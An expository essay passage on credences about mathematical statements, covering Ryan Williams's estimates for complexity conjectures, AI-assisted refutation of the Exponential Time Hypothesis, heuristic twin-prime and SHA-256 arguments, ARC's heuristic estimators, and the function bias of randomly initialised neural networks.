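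The case for 10% on this one digit therefore needs another argument, and the best seems to be Thorn's point about accuracy, applied to a batch of distant digits. If a tenth of them are 7s, a credence of 10% that each one is a 7 gives an average squared error of 0.09, and a credence of 97% gives about 0.85. No one has a reason to treat the 10¹⁰⁰th digit differently from the others.

### Recorded credences about conjectures

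Credences about nearer digits of π are easy to check, because a person can write down a thousand of them and then look up the answers. Credences about mathematical conjectures are harder to check, because few people record numerical ones and the answers can take decades.

One exception is the computer scientist Ryan Williams, who published a list of estimated likelihoods in 2018. Four of his estimates were:

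| Statement | Rough meaning | Williams's probability |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find | 80% |
| NEXP = coNEXP | If the "yes" answers to a problem have proofs of at most exponential length, so do the "no" answers | 80% |
| TC⁰ = NC¹ | Simple circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble neural networks, can compute everything that Boolean formulas of moderate size can | 50% |
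| EXP ≠ NEXP | The same as P ≠ NP, but with exponential time limits | 45% |

Williams said that the order of his estimates mattered more than the exact values. Three of the statements he assessed are linked by known implications, and his estimates are consistent with them. EXP ≠ NEXP (45%) would imply P ≠ NP (80%), so it can't be the more probable of the two. Likewise, EXP = NEXP (55%) would imply NEXP = coNEXP (80%). A trader couldn't use these implications to guarantee a profit by betting against his estimates, although Williams may be wrong about all three statements.

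Williams told Peterman, in an interview about the list in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that his figure for P ≠ NP was originally about 75% and that he raised it after his colleague Scott Aaronson objected. Most researchers are much more confident than Williams. He is cautious because surprisingly fast algorithms turn up all the time, whereas proofs that a problem is hard nearly always confirm what people already expected.

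The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Williams's 20% probability for P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high. He said that people who cite past surprises pick a few cases and ignore the many theorems that went as expected, and that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

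In October 2026, AI systems settled two related questions about a problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three variables, and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables. Williams explained to Peterman a faster method than trying them all. Each condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a program can try only the other seven and then move on to another condition. This takes about 7^(n/3) ≈ 1.91ⁿ steps.

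The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the claim that improvements of this kind have a limit. Under ETH, there is some number c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. The strong version, SETH, is about longer conditions. It implies that for any number b below 2, such as 1.999, bⁿ steps are not enough when the conditions are long enough.

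Both hypotheses are false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that works for conditions of any fixed length. The exponent in its running time is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every c above 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

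Refuting ETH does not settle P versus NP, because proving P = NP would require a far faster algorithm. Nor does it disprove the many results that researchers had derived from ETH. For example, ETH implies that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time in n. Fortnow points out that such consequences may still be true. The refutation is therefore an undercutting defeater for them rather than a rebutting one.

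### How the credences fared

Williams had doubted SETH for years. Before the refutation, he told Peterman that he was "on the record as not believing" it, which Peterman described as a minority opinion. He originally doubted it because similar problems already had algorithms that beat exhaustive search, so he saw nothing special about the one SETH concerns.

Others shared his doubts. *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) states that the previous decade's results had cast doubt on SETH. The abstract of *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk from before the refutation, reports no consensus about either hypothesis.

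ETH implies P ≠ NP, so Williams, who gives P ≠ NP 80%, can't consistently give ETH more than 80%. Someone who was 99% sure of P ≠ NP could be almost as sure of ETH. The refutation lends some support to Williams's general view of algorithms, since it is the sort of surprise he expected. Fortnow's point about the lack of recent surprises is weaker than it was in 2018, although his confidence in P ≠ NP may still prove justified.

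The evidence for P ≠ NP also looks a little weaker. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from about two years earlier that lists reasons for believing P ≠ NP. One is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, though the note doesn't count this as mathematical evidence. People had also failed for decades to find a 3-SAT algorithm that would refute ETH. But the note gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and the refutation doesn't affect this reason.

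None of this shows whether Williams's numbers are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements he gives 80% turn out to be true, and so on. Suppose a forecaster had given 80% to SETH being false, and we thought it equally likely that such claims by this forecaster come true 80% or 60% of the time. After the refutation, the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated would rise from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

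Counting ETH as a further success would add very little, because any refutation of ETH also refutes SETH, and the two results came from the same proof. Williams's disbelief in SETH was also partly a working method. He told Peterman that he hardly cared whether SETH was true, because trying to refute it led him to good ideas about other problems.

Forecasts of *when* someone will settle a conjecture are easier to score, but they depend on mathematicians and computers as well as mathematics. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, discuss a 2010 *New Scientist* article that used 18 solved conjectures to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. No one had solved it by then. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette later used 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved, and their simplest model gave each open conjecture about a 1% chance of being solved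 per year. At that rate, the probability of a solution within 14 years is 13%.

The lower figure did better in this case, but one failure is weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. Hisano and Sornette acknowledged that mathematical research changes too much over time for their data to support firm conclusions. Their data ended in 2012, long before AI systems began to refute famous hypotheses.

We would need about 30 independent, settled claims to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time from one whose claims come true 60% of the time. On average, 24 would be true for the first forecaster and 18 for the second. Lipton and Regan noted that for conjectures in complexity theory, there are polls and plenty of talk about bets on P versus NP, but little data on the odds people give to anything else.

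## Twin primes and a hash function: treating a fixed object as if it were random

Ryan Williams used his judgment to set odds on open conjectures. Number theorists can often calculate such odds by treating the primes as if they were random. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. A short calculation gives this conjecture a probability of 1 and also predicts how many pairs there are below any given number. The predicted counts are very accurate, even though the primes are not random. But nearly the same calculation gives a probability of 1 to a statement that is plainly false.

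### Counting twin primes as if they were random

By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x whole numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 100 million, this is about one in 18. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modeling the primes as a random set that contains each whole number x above 2 with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. If a statement is true of nearly every set drawn this way, the Cramér model gives some reason to think it is also true of the primes.

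Christiano and colleagues base such arguments on a more general rule they call the presumption of independence. Someone who has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how they are related should multiply the estimates to get the probability of both. The rule is only a default, and anyone who finds a connection between A and B should revise the result. Pollock derives a similar default from counting theorems, which show that nearly all pairs of subsets of a large finite set overlap about as much as independence would predict.

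Let x be a random whole number from 1 to N. The probability that x is prime is about 1/ln N, and so is the probability that x + 2 is prime. If we assume the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so we expect about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. For N = 10⁸ this is about 295,000, but the true count is 440,312.

Part of the error comes from applying the density of primes at 100 million to all smaller numbers, where primes are more common. Summing 1/ln²x over every x in the range fixes this and raises the estimate to about 333,500.

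The rest of the error comes from connections between x and x + 2. If x is an odd number, x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. If the two numbers were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact this happens only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3, so we should multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives the factor

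(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

Multiplying all the factors gives 2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32. Half of this, about 0.66, is called the twin prime constant.

| Method | Twin prime pairs up to 10⁸ |
|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 294,706 |
| 1.32 × N/ln²N | 389,107 |
| Sum of 1/ln²x | 333,530 |
| 1.32 × sum of 1/ln²x | 440,368 |
| True count | 440,312 |

The best estimate is off by only 56 pairs. If the pairs were independent random events, the count would typically differ from its expected value by several hundred.

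The presumption of independence doesn't always work this well. Christiano and colleagues use it to derive the density 1/ln x, by treating divisibility by each smaller prime p as an independent event with probability 1/p and solving for the density. But the product of 1 − 1/p over the actual primes below x is only about 0.56/ln x, by a theorem Franz Mertens proved in 1874. Near 100 million, this is one number in 33 instead of one in 18. The events aren't independent, because a number up to x can't be divisible by two different primes both greater than √x.

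### Pairs that differ by 1

The uncorrected calculation doesn't depend on the two numbers being 2 apart, so it also predicts about 333,500 pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1 up to 10⁸. As N grows, the expected number of pairs grows without limit, and if the pairs are independent events, infinitely many of them occur with probability 1. But there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

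The correction factors give the right answer once someone thinks to apply them. The chance that x and x + 1 are both odd is 0, not 1/4, so the factor for the prime 2 is 0. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (Gou, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the general factor for primes that differ by h, which is 0 for every odd h. For h = 6 it is about 2.64, so pairs of primes that differ by 6 should be about twice as common as twin primes.

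Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, of which chance is usually the less serious. For example, the corrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A random count with an average of 1.6 reaches four or more about 7% of the time, so this result is mildly surprising but no reason to doubt the method.

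The other kind is the risk of an overlooked connection, which they call defeasibility. When someone points out that x or x + 1 must be even, the probability of infinitely many prime pairs x, x + 1 drops from 1 to 0. The original probability of 1 measured only chance, so it didn't reflect this risk.

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a less obvious example. If we presume that being a sum of two cubes is independent of being a cube, we should expect about one solution in positive whole numbers up to 100, about three up to a million, and infinitely many overall. A search up to a million finds none. Under the random model, this has a probability of about 5%, so it could be chance. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions aren't independent. A closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions,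 there are none at all, and the probability of a solution again falls from 1 to 0.

By the same kind of argument, the equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and no one disproved this until 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

### The twin prime conjecture in late 2026

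The twin prime conjecture is still open. The closest results that don't rely on unproved assumptions show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most some fixed number. Yitang Zhang proved this in 2013 with a bound of 70 million, and other mathematicians soon reduced the bound to 246. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240. Days later the statistician Weijie Su announced a bound of 186, which he reached with an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

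Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture itself was still far off. These proofs use sieves, which filter out numbers with small prime factors. Sieves generally can't distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, a limitation mathematicians call the parity barrier. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, explains that using a sieve to pick out only pairs of primes would require information about the primes that no one is close to having.

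A more promising route relies on an unproved assumption, the Ratios Conjecture, which predicts the average values of certain fractions built from the Riemann zeta function. Lee recently announced a proof of the twin prime conjecture that assumes the Ratios Conjecture. Gou and colleagues use the same conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis to derive a formula for how common prime pairs are at every fixed distance, with the same correction factors as the heuristic argument. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, which would leave only the Ratios Conjecture unproved.

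Gou and colleagues also prove a version of the formula for polynomials instead of whole numbers, without any unproved assumption. Polynomials that don't factor take the place of primes, and the coefficients come from a finite number system with more than 10²⁰⁰ elements. Because polynomials resemble whole numbers in many ways, this proof is good evidence that the heuristic captures the right connections.

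It would therefore be very surprising if someone found a new connection that changed the estimate for twin primes much. This confidence comes from the accurate counts and the results for similar problems. It doesn't come from the calculated probability of 1, because the calculation for x and x + 1 gave the same probability.

### Whether a hash function ever outputs all zeros

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues ask how likely it is that at least one 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. SHA-256 is a published procedure with no random steps, so whether such an input exists is already fixed. But there are 2²⁵⁶ 256-bit inputs, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to try.

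The heuristic argument applies the presumption of independence three times:

1. It follows random input bits through the function and treats the inputs to each operation as independent. Essentially every bit along the way, including each output bit, then has probability 1/2 of being 0.
2. It treats the 256 output bits as independent of each other, so any particular input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.
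3. It treats the outputs for different inputs as independent. The probability that none of them is all zeros is then (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) multiplied by itself 2²⁵⁶ times.

For large n, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is very close to 1/e, or about 0.37. So the probability that at least one input gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. The size of the function hardly matters. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the probability is 1 − (255/256)²⁵⁶, also about 0.63.

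The third step is the easiest to defeat. Suppose someone proved that SHA-256 never gives two 256-bit inputs the same output. There are as many inputs as possible outputs, so every output would occur once, including all zeros, and the probability that some input gives all zeros would rise from 0.63 to 1. The first two steps would still be correct, because a random input would still give all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

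A defeater for the first two steps would have to show that SHA-256 favors or avoids particular outputs. Christiano and colleagues note that it is easy to find arguments that change the probability of all zeros for a random input by around 2⁻²⁵⁶. For example, trying a single input and getting all zeros would do this. An argument that changed the probability by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis.

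### Heuristic estimators

People who use these arguments have to judge for themselves which connections matter. In a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, Christiano and colleagues seek an algorithm that makes this judgment by explicit rules. The algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess at the quantity's value. They compare it to a proof checker, which checks whether a proposed proof is valid, but the estimator would give an answer even when the arguments fall short of a proof. It also has to accept several arguments at once, because a later argument can overturn an earlier one.

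Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given the set of arguments Π. To estimate the probability that a statement is true, Y can be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Christiano and colleagues propose six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant, such as 7, is the constant itself.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
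- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some argument based on it keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator has.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the estimates of X and Y.

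The conditions on irrelevance and independence are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" precisely. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

Even a simple estimator can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and always guesses the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that no one can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then also 0 or 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2 for each. Exactly one of the products is 1, so they add up to 1, but the guesses add up to 2. A sensible estimate for each would be 1/4.

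Combining arguments can also be difficult. Suppose a map has one-way roads between towns, each road has a number, and a tour visits every town once before returning to its start. The value of a tour is the product of the numbers on its roads, and the task is to estimate the total value of all tours. One argument uses the average number on the roads leaving each town, and another uses the average on the roads entering it. If some roads have negative numbers, one argument can give a positive total and the other a negative one. Christiano and colleagues merge the two estimates by presuming independence again, but they have no method that works for every pair of arguments.

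They deliberately don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C can each be 1 or −1, and the estimator initially guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A is 1 should raise the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof makes the guess worse. Someone who knew all three values could exploit this by showing the estimator only the misleading proofs.

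Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, contrasts this project with logical induction, the market of traders described in the previous section. A logical inductor could learn to rely on the twin-prime argument after many similar arguments succeed, but it wouldn't automatically recognize the argument as good. A heuristic estimator is supposed to respond to the argument itself.

### Errors that an estimator could predict

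Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the average is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

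Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimates to average 90. The first proof might raise the estimate or lower it, but the estimator shouldn't be able to predict which. In symbols, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This condition is called iterated estimation. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator also can't use its estimate of another quantity X to predict its error about Y. If high estimates of X tended to go with estimates of Y that were too low, the estimator could improve its estimates of Y by adding a multiple of its estimates of X.

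Both conditions concern an estimator's expected values, not its accuracy. Suppose an estimator gives high digits more probability, so that each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 7 and the first estimate for their sum is 140. Under its own probabilities, a proof of the first digit will leave this estimate unchanged on average, because that digit's expected value is also 7. If the estimator updates consistently, it can meet both conditions and still start with an estimate 62 too high. This is a version of Pollock's complaint that subjective probability leaves too many choices open when consistency is the only requirement.

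The obvious remedy is to require that the errors average zero over some collection of problems. Christiano and colleagues tried this for two kinds of problem and found serious obstacles. In one kind, the task was to estimate the average product of several random quantities with a joint normal distribution. They proved that even for a simple type of estimator, meeting the requirement is as hard as some counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

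The other was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To find the permanent, one picks one number from each row and each column, multiplies them, and adds up the results for every possible choice. A formula fitted by linear regression had errors that averaged zero but sometimes gave a negative estimate for a table of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more sensible formula avoided this mistake, but its errors did not meet the requirement. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. Accuracy is still worth measuring, though, because the count up to 10⁸ is much better evidence for the twin-prime formula than its consistency is.

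### What the number is a proportion of

Some heuristic numbers estimate ordinary proportions. The share of whole numbers x up to 10⁸ for which x and x + 2 are both prime is 440,312 in 100 million, or about 0.0044. Like the rate of primes among odd 1,024-bit numbers, this share is a nomic probability. The heuristic argument estimates it without counting the pairs.

The twin prime conjecture, like any mathematical statement, has a nomic probability of 1 or 0, and no one yet knows which. The probability of 1 in the heuristic argument is instead a proportion of the random sets in the Cramér model, nearly all of which contain infinitely many pairs of numbers that differ by 2. Nearly all of them also contain infinitely many pairs that differ by 1, but the set of primes does not.

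Applying the model to the primes is therefore a kind of direct inference, and it has the same problem of choosing a reference class. Someone could limit the random sets to those that share some property with the primes. Requiring all members above 2 to be odd improves the model, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people could reach any conclusion they liked if they were free to choose any property. For example, the property "contains no twin primes above a trillion, or is the set of primes" makes the twin prime conjecture look almost certainly false.

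The 0.63 for SHA-256 can be read as either of two proportions. About 63% of all functions from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs give all zeros for at least one input. If SHA-256 behaves like a typical function, it also produces about 63% of the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs across all 256-bit inputs.

The second reading is more useful because it concerns the actual function and we can test a smaller version of it. We could run SHA-256 on all 65,536 16-bit inputs and keep the first 16 bits of each output. If the independence assumptions are good, about 41,400 of the 65,536 possible outputs should appear. All zeros is then one of the possible outputs, much as the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is one of many distant digits.

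A heuristic estimate can also guide someone's credence, but the two don't have to be equal. Someone might accept that the best available argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1 and still have a credence of 99.9% in it, because the argument may have missed something. The estimate is the credence that would be reasonable if the arguments given to the estimator were the only relevant ones. This makes it similar to a conditional probability, with arguments in place of evidence. The estimate can't include the risk of its own revision, because that risk depends on arguments the estimator hasn't received.

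### Whether statistics and logic belong together

A former ARC researcher doubted that a single theory could cover both proofs and statistical arguments. Statisticians choose a model and assume that certain quantities in it are independent, whereas the independence of two mathematical properties is a matter of mathematical fact. For example, 1/4 of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and 1/6 are divisible by 6, but 1/12 are divisible by both, not 1/24. Among even numbers, the two properties are independent, since 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. But the way to establish this is to prove that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are exactly the multiples of 12, and after that proof a statistical argument adds nothing.

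On this view, heuristic arguments work in number theory because simple models often fit, as they do in many other fields. The presumption of independence is then a useful habit for mathematicians, but there need not be a general theory behind it.

The researcher later changed position, because some facts about programs seem to need both kinds of reasoning. Suppose a program takes a whole number x near 100 million and sounds an alarm if x and x + 1 are both prime, or if the SHA-256 hash of x starts with 20 zero bits. A purely statistical argument gives the first condition a probability of about 1 in 339, which is far too high, because one of the two numbers is always even. For the second condition, no known proof gives the rate without trying the inputs, but the presumption of independence gives about one in a million. The best estimate of how often the alarm sounds therefore uses a proof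 for the first condition and statistics for the second.

Doing the proof first and the statistics afterward is enough here because the two conditions are separate, but it isn't enough when a proof reveals only part of a connection, or when two arguments give conflicting estimates, as in the example of the tours. Those cases also require a rule for how much each argument should change the estimate, and neither logic nor the choice of a statistical model provides one.

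This reply shows that the problem is real, but not that it has a general solution. ARC's researchers hope that whenever a program has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random program, something in the program's structure explains it. They call this the no-coincidence principle. In its broadest form, it faces two obstacles. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some reasons may be impossible to prove. Cryptographers can also hide a program's structure so well that finding it without a secret key would take far too long.

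Neither obstacle rules out a heuristic estimator, because an estimator only has to evaluate the arguments that people give it. Proof checkers are similarly useful even though many true statements have no proof.

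## A network with randomly drawn weights: proportions over possible networks

The Cramér model replaces the primes, which nobody drew at random, with random sets. Researchers also study neural networks through random stand-ins, but a real network does start out random, because a program draws its weights at random before training. A claim such as "a network like this does F with probability p" can therefore mean that p is the share of the networks the program might have produced that do F.

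### The random-weight ensemble

A random-weight ensemble is the set of all networks of one architecture, together with a probability distribution over their weights. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths, and the function each neuron applies. Wu and colleagues draw the 327,680 weights of their test network from such an ensemble.

The probability of F in the ensemble is the total probability of the weight settings at which the network does F. Each network is deterministic, so each setting counts either in full or not at all. The toy network's 0.37, for a random weight and an input of 3, was a probability of this kind. With 327,680 weights, the settings that produce F are harder to work out, but we can estimate their total probability by drawing 10,000 networks, running them all on the same input and counting how many do F.

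A probability over randomly drawn networks is, like Pollock's nomic probability, a proportion of possible cases, most of which never occur. But Pollock postulates a proportion function that nobody can specify independently, whereas a single line of code can usually specify the distribution of an ensemble. People who disagree about a proportion can settle the matter by calculating it or drawing more networks. The members of the ensemble are also mathematical objects, so the proportion does not depend on possible worlds, as in the earlier case of odd numbers.

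Proportions over possible networks depend on a distribution that someone has to choose. In a finite class of numbers, the proportions can be found by counting. Weights vary continuously, so the proportions depend on how much probability is assigned to each region of weight space, and the phrase "a network like this" doesn't specify that. If G is the property of being a network whose weights a program drew from a stated distribution, prob(F/G) should equal the ensemble figure. If G is only the property of having a certain architecture, prob(F/G) also covers every other way people could come to set the weights, and no one knows its value.

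### Counting functions and counting networks

Pollock has a theorem that seems to avoid the choice. In a set of 10,000,000 objects, 99% of the subsets have sizes within about 0.08% of 5,000,000. So if someone is about to pick a subset and asks how many members it will have, "about 5,000,000" is a very safe answer. Pollock concludes that if we know nothing else about two properties F and G, it is defeasibly reasonable to assume that prob(F/G) is 0.5.

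A yes-or-no function also picks out a subset, the inputs for which it outputs yes. The theorem therefore implies that nearly all yes-or-no functions on 10,000,000 inputs output yes for about half of them. With only 128 inputs, the proportion varies more, but 94% of the functions still output yes for between 54 and 74 inputs. The same need not be true of networks with randomly drawn weights.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that this is wrong for one of the simplest networks. Their perceptron takes n inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the sum is above zero. It has no threshold term, which would be an extra random number added to the sum. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of inputs, and the perceptron always outputs no for the combination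 that is all 0s, so the number of yes answers can range from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Every number in that range is equally likely for any distribution of weights that stays the same when the sign of a weight is flipped, such as a bell curve centered on zero.

With n = 7 there are 128 possible inputs. The probability that a random perceptron outputs yes for between 54 and 74 of them is only 16%, and the probability that it outputs no for all of them is 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the probability of no for every input would be 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

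The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterward. Once the sizes are fixed, all 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each combination gives a different number of yes answers. An input selects a set of weights to add up. For each input, take the positive weights it selects and the negative weights it leaves out. Ignoring signs, the total size of this set is greater than the total size of all the negative weights exactly when the input's sum is above zero. Each set of weights arises from exactly one input in this way, so the number of yes answers is the number of sets with a larger total size than the set of negative weights. As the signs vary, the set of negative weights takes every place exactly once in the ranking of sets by total size.

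Suppose the two weights of a small perceptron have sizes 1 and 3. The four possible subsets of these sizes have totals 0, 1, 3 and 4. If only the weight of size 1 is negative, two subsets have a total larger than 1, and the perceptron outputs yes for two inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The other three combinations of signs give zero, one and three yes answers.

This perceptron has only four possible inputs, so we can compare several ways of measuring the same thing. The columns give the probability of each number of yes answers.

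| What has equal weight, or how the function arises | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 yes-or-no functions, equally weighted | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| The 6 functions the perceptron can compute, equally weighted | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A perceptron with random weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The same perceptron, with inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

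The last row agrees with Pollock's "about half", but for an unrelated reason. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the sum, so opposite inputs always get opposite answers. Mingard and colleagues treat this as peculiar to a perceptron without a threshold term. Adding hidden layers or a threshold term with a wide enough spread makes lopsided functions common again.

Pollock has heard the objection that theorems like his must contain a hidden assumption about uniform distributions. He replies that the proof only counts subsets and makes no such assumption. That is true of the theorem, but anyone who applies it to a particular network treats the network's function as an arbitrary subset, and giving every function the same weight is only one row in the table. His own rules for defeaters give the right result here, because learning that a function comes from a random perceptron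 lowers the probability of 54 to 74 yes answers from 94% to 16%, which undercuts the inference. The default of one half is still reasonable for someone who knows nothing about where a function came from, but people usually know something about that.

### The bias toward simple functions

Only one function outputs no for every input pattern, and a perceptron with n input units can compute only n functions that output yes for exactly one pattern. It can compute far more functions with an intermediate number of yes answers. Each possible number of yes answers has the same total probability, so functions that give nearly every pattern the same answer are more probable, on average, than functions with a more even split. With seven input units, the all-no function has probability 1/128, and the seven functions with a single yes have an average probability of 1/896.

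Deeper networks have a more general bias toward simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew 100 million settings of the weights for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded how often each function appeared on the same 128 inputs. The neurons applied tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how hard its list of 128 answers is to compress, so a list that alternates between yes and no is very simple.

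The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of such functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so every level of complexity had about the same total probability. If all functions were equally likely, a random draw would almost always produce a complex one.

These figures are for weights with a standard deviation of 1 on the paper's scale. When Mingard and colleagues raised it to 8 and kept the same architecture, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but nearly all the functions drawn were complex because complex functions are so numerous. Whether "a random network of this kind" tends to compute a simple function can therefore depend on the standard deviation, which the phrase doesn't specify. It also depends on the activation function, because the bias toward simple functions barely changed with the standard deviation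 when the neurons applied ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The difference also affected what the networks learned. The researchers trained them on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks that started with the larger weights made significantly more errors when the function to be learned was simple. The researchers also picked functions with equal probability from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data, and these did no better than guessing on the test inputs. This is a practical reason not to treat all functions as equally likely, since learning 64 answers would then give no information about the rest.

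This is partly because simple functions leave many weights free. If a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights can have any values without changing the output. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space.

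The simplicity bias is not inevitable, though. Earlier findings trace it to the ReLU activation function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on those findings by using training to search for other activation functions. For several kinds of task, including regression and tabular data, the best ones found made complex functions more likely. For images, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother relative GELU.

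### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

An ensemble of networks is easier to describe when the networks are wide. For a fixed input, each output is a sum of terms, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer, and each term has its own random weight. By the central limit theorem, this sum follows a bell curve across the ensemble. The outputs for several inputs follow a joint bell curve, so their averages, variances and correlations determine all their probabilities. Mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. A random network is exactly a Gaussian process only in the limit of infinite width, but the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/width.

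The correlations can be calculated layer by layer. For two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other, the correlation between the outputs of a ReLU network without threshold terms, across the ensemble, is 1/π ≈ 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.68 with four. Two unrelated inputs are roughly at right angles when each consists of many numbers. If "yes" means a positive output, a random network with four hidden layers gives both inputs the same answer with a probability of about 74%. With more layers the correlation approaches 1, and the network gives nearly every input the same answer.

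Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this doesn't happen. The activation function must be nonlinear and average zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU doesn't, because it averages 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, but it does if we subtract that average from its output. With such a function, the correlation between different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth, provided the width grows fast enough, and the outputs become nearly independent. A typical network then outputs yes for about half of a large set of inputs, as in Pollock's theorem.

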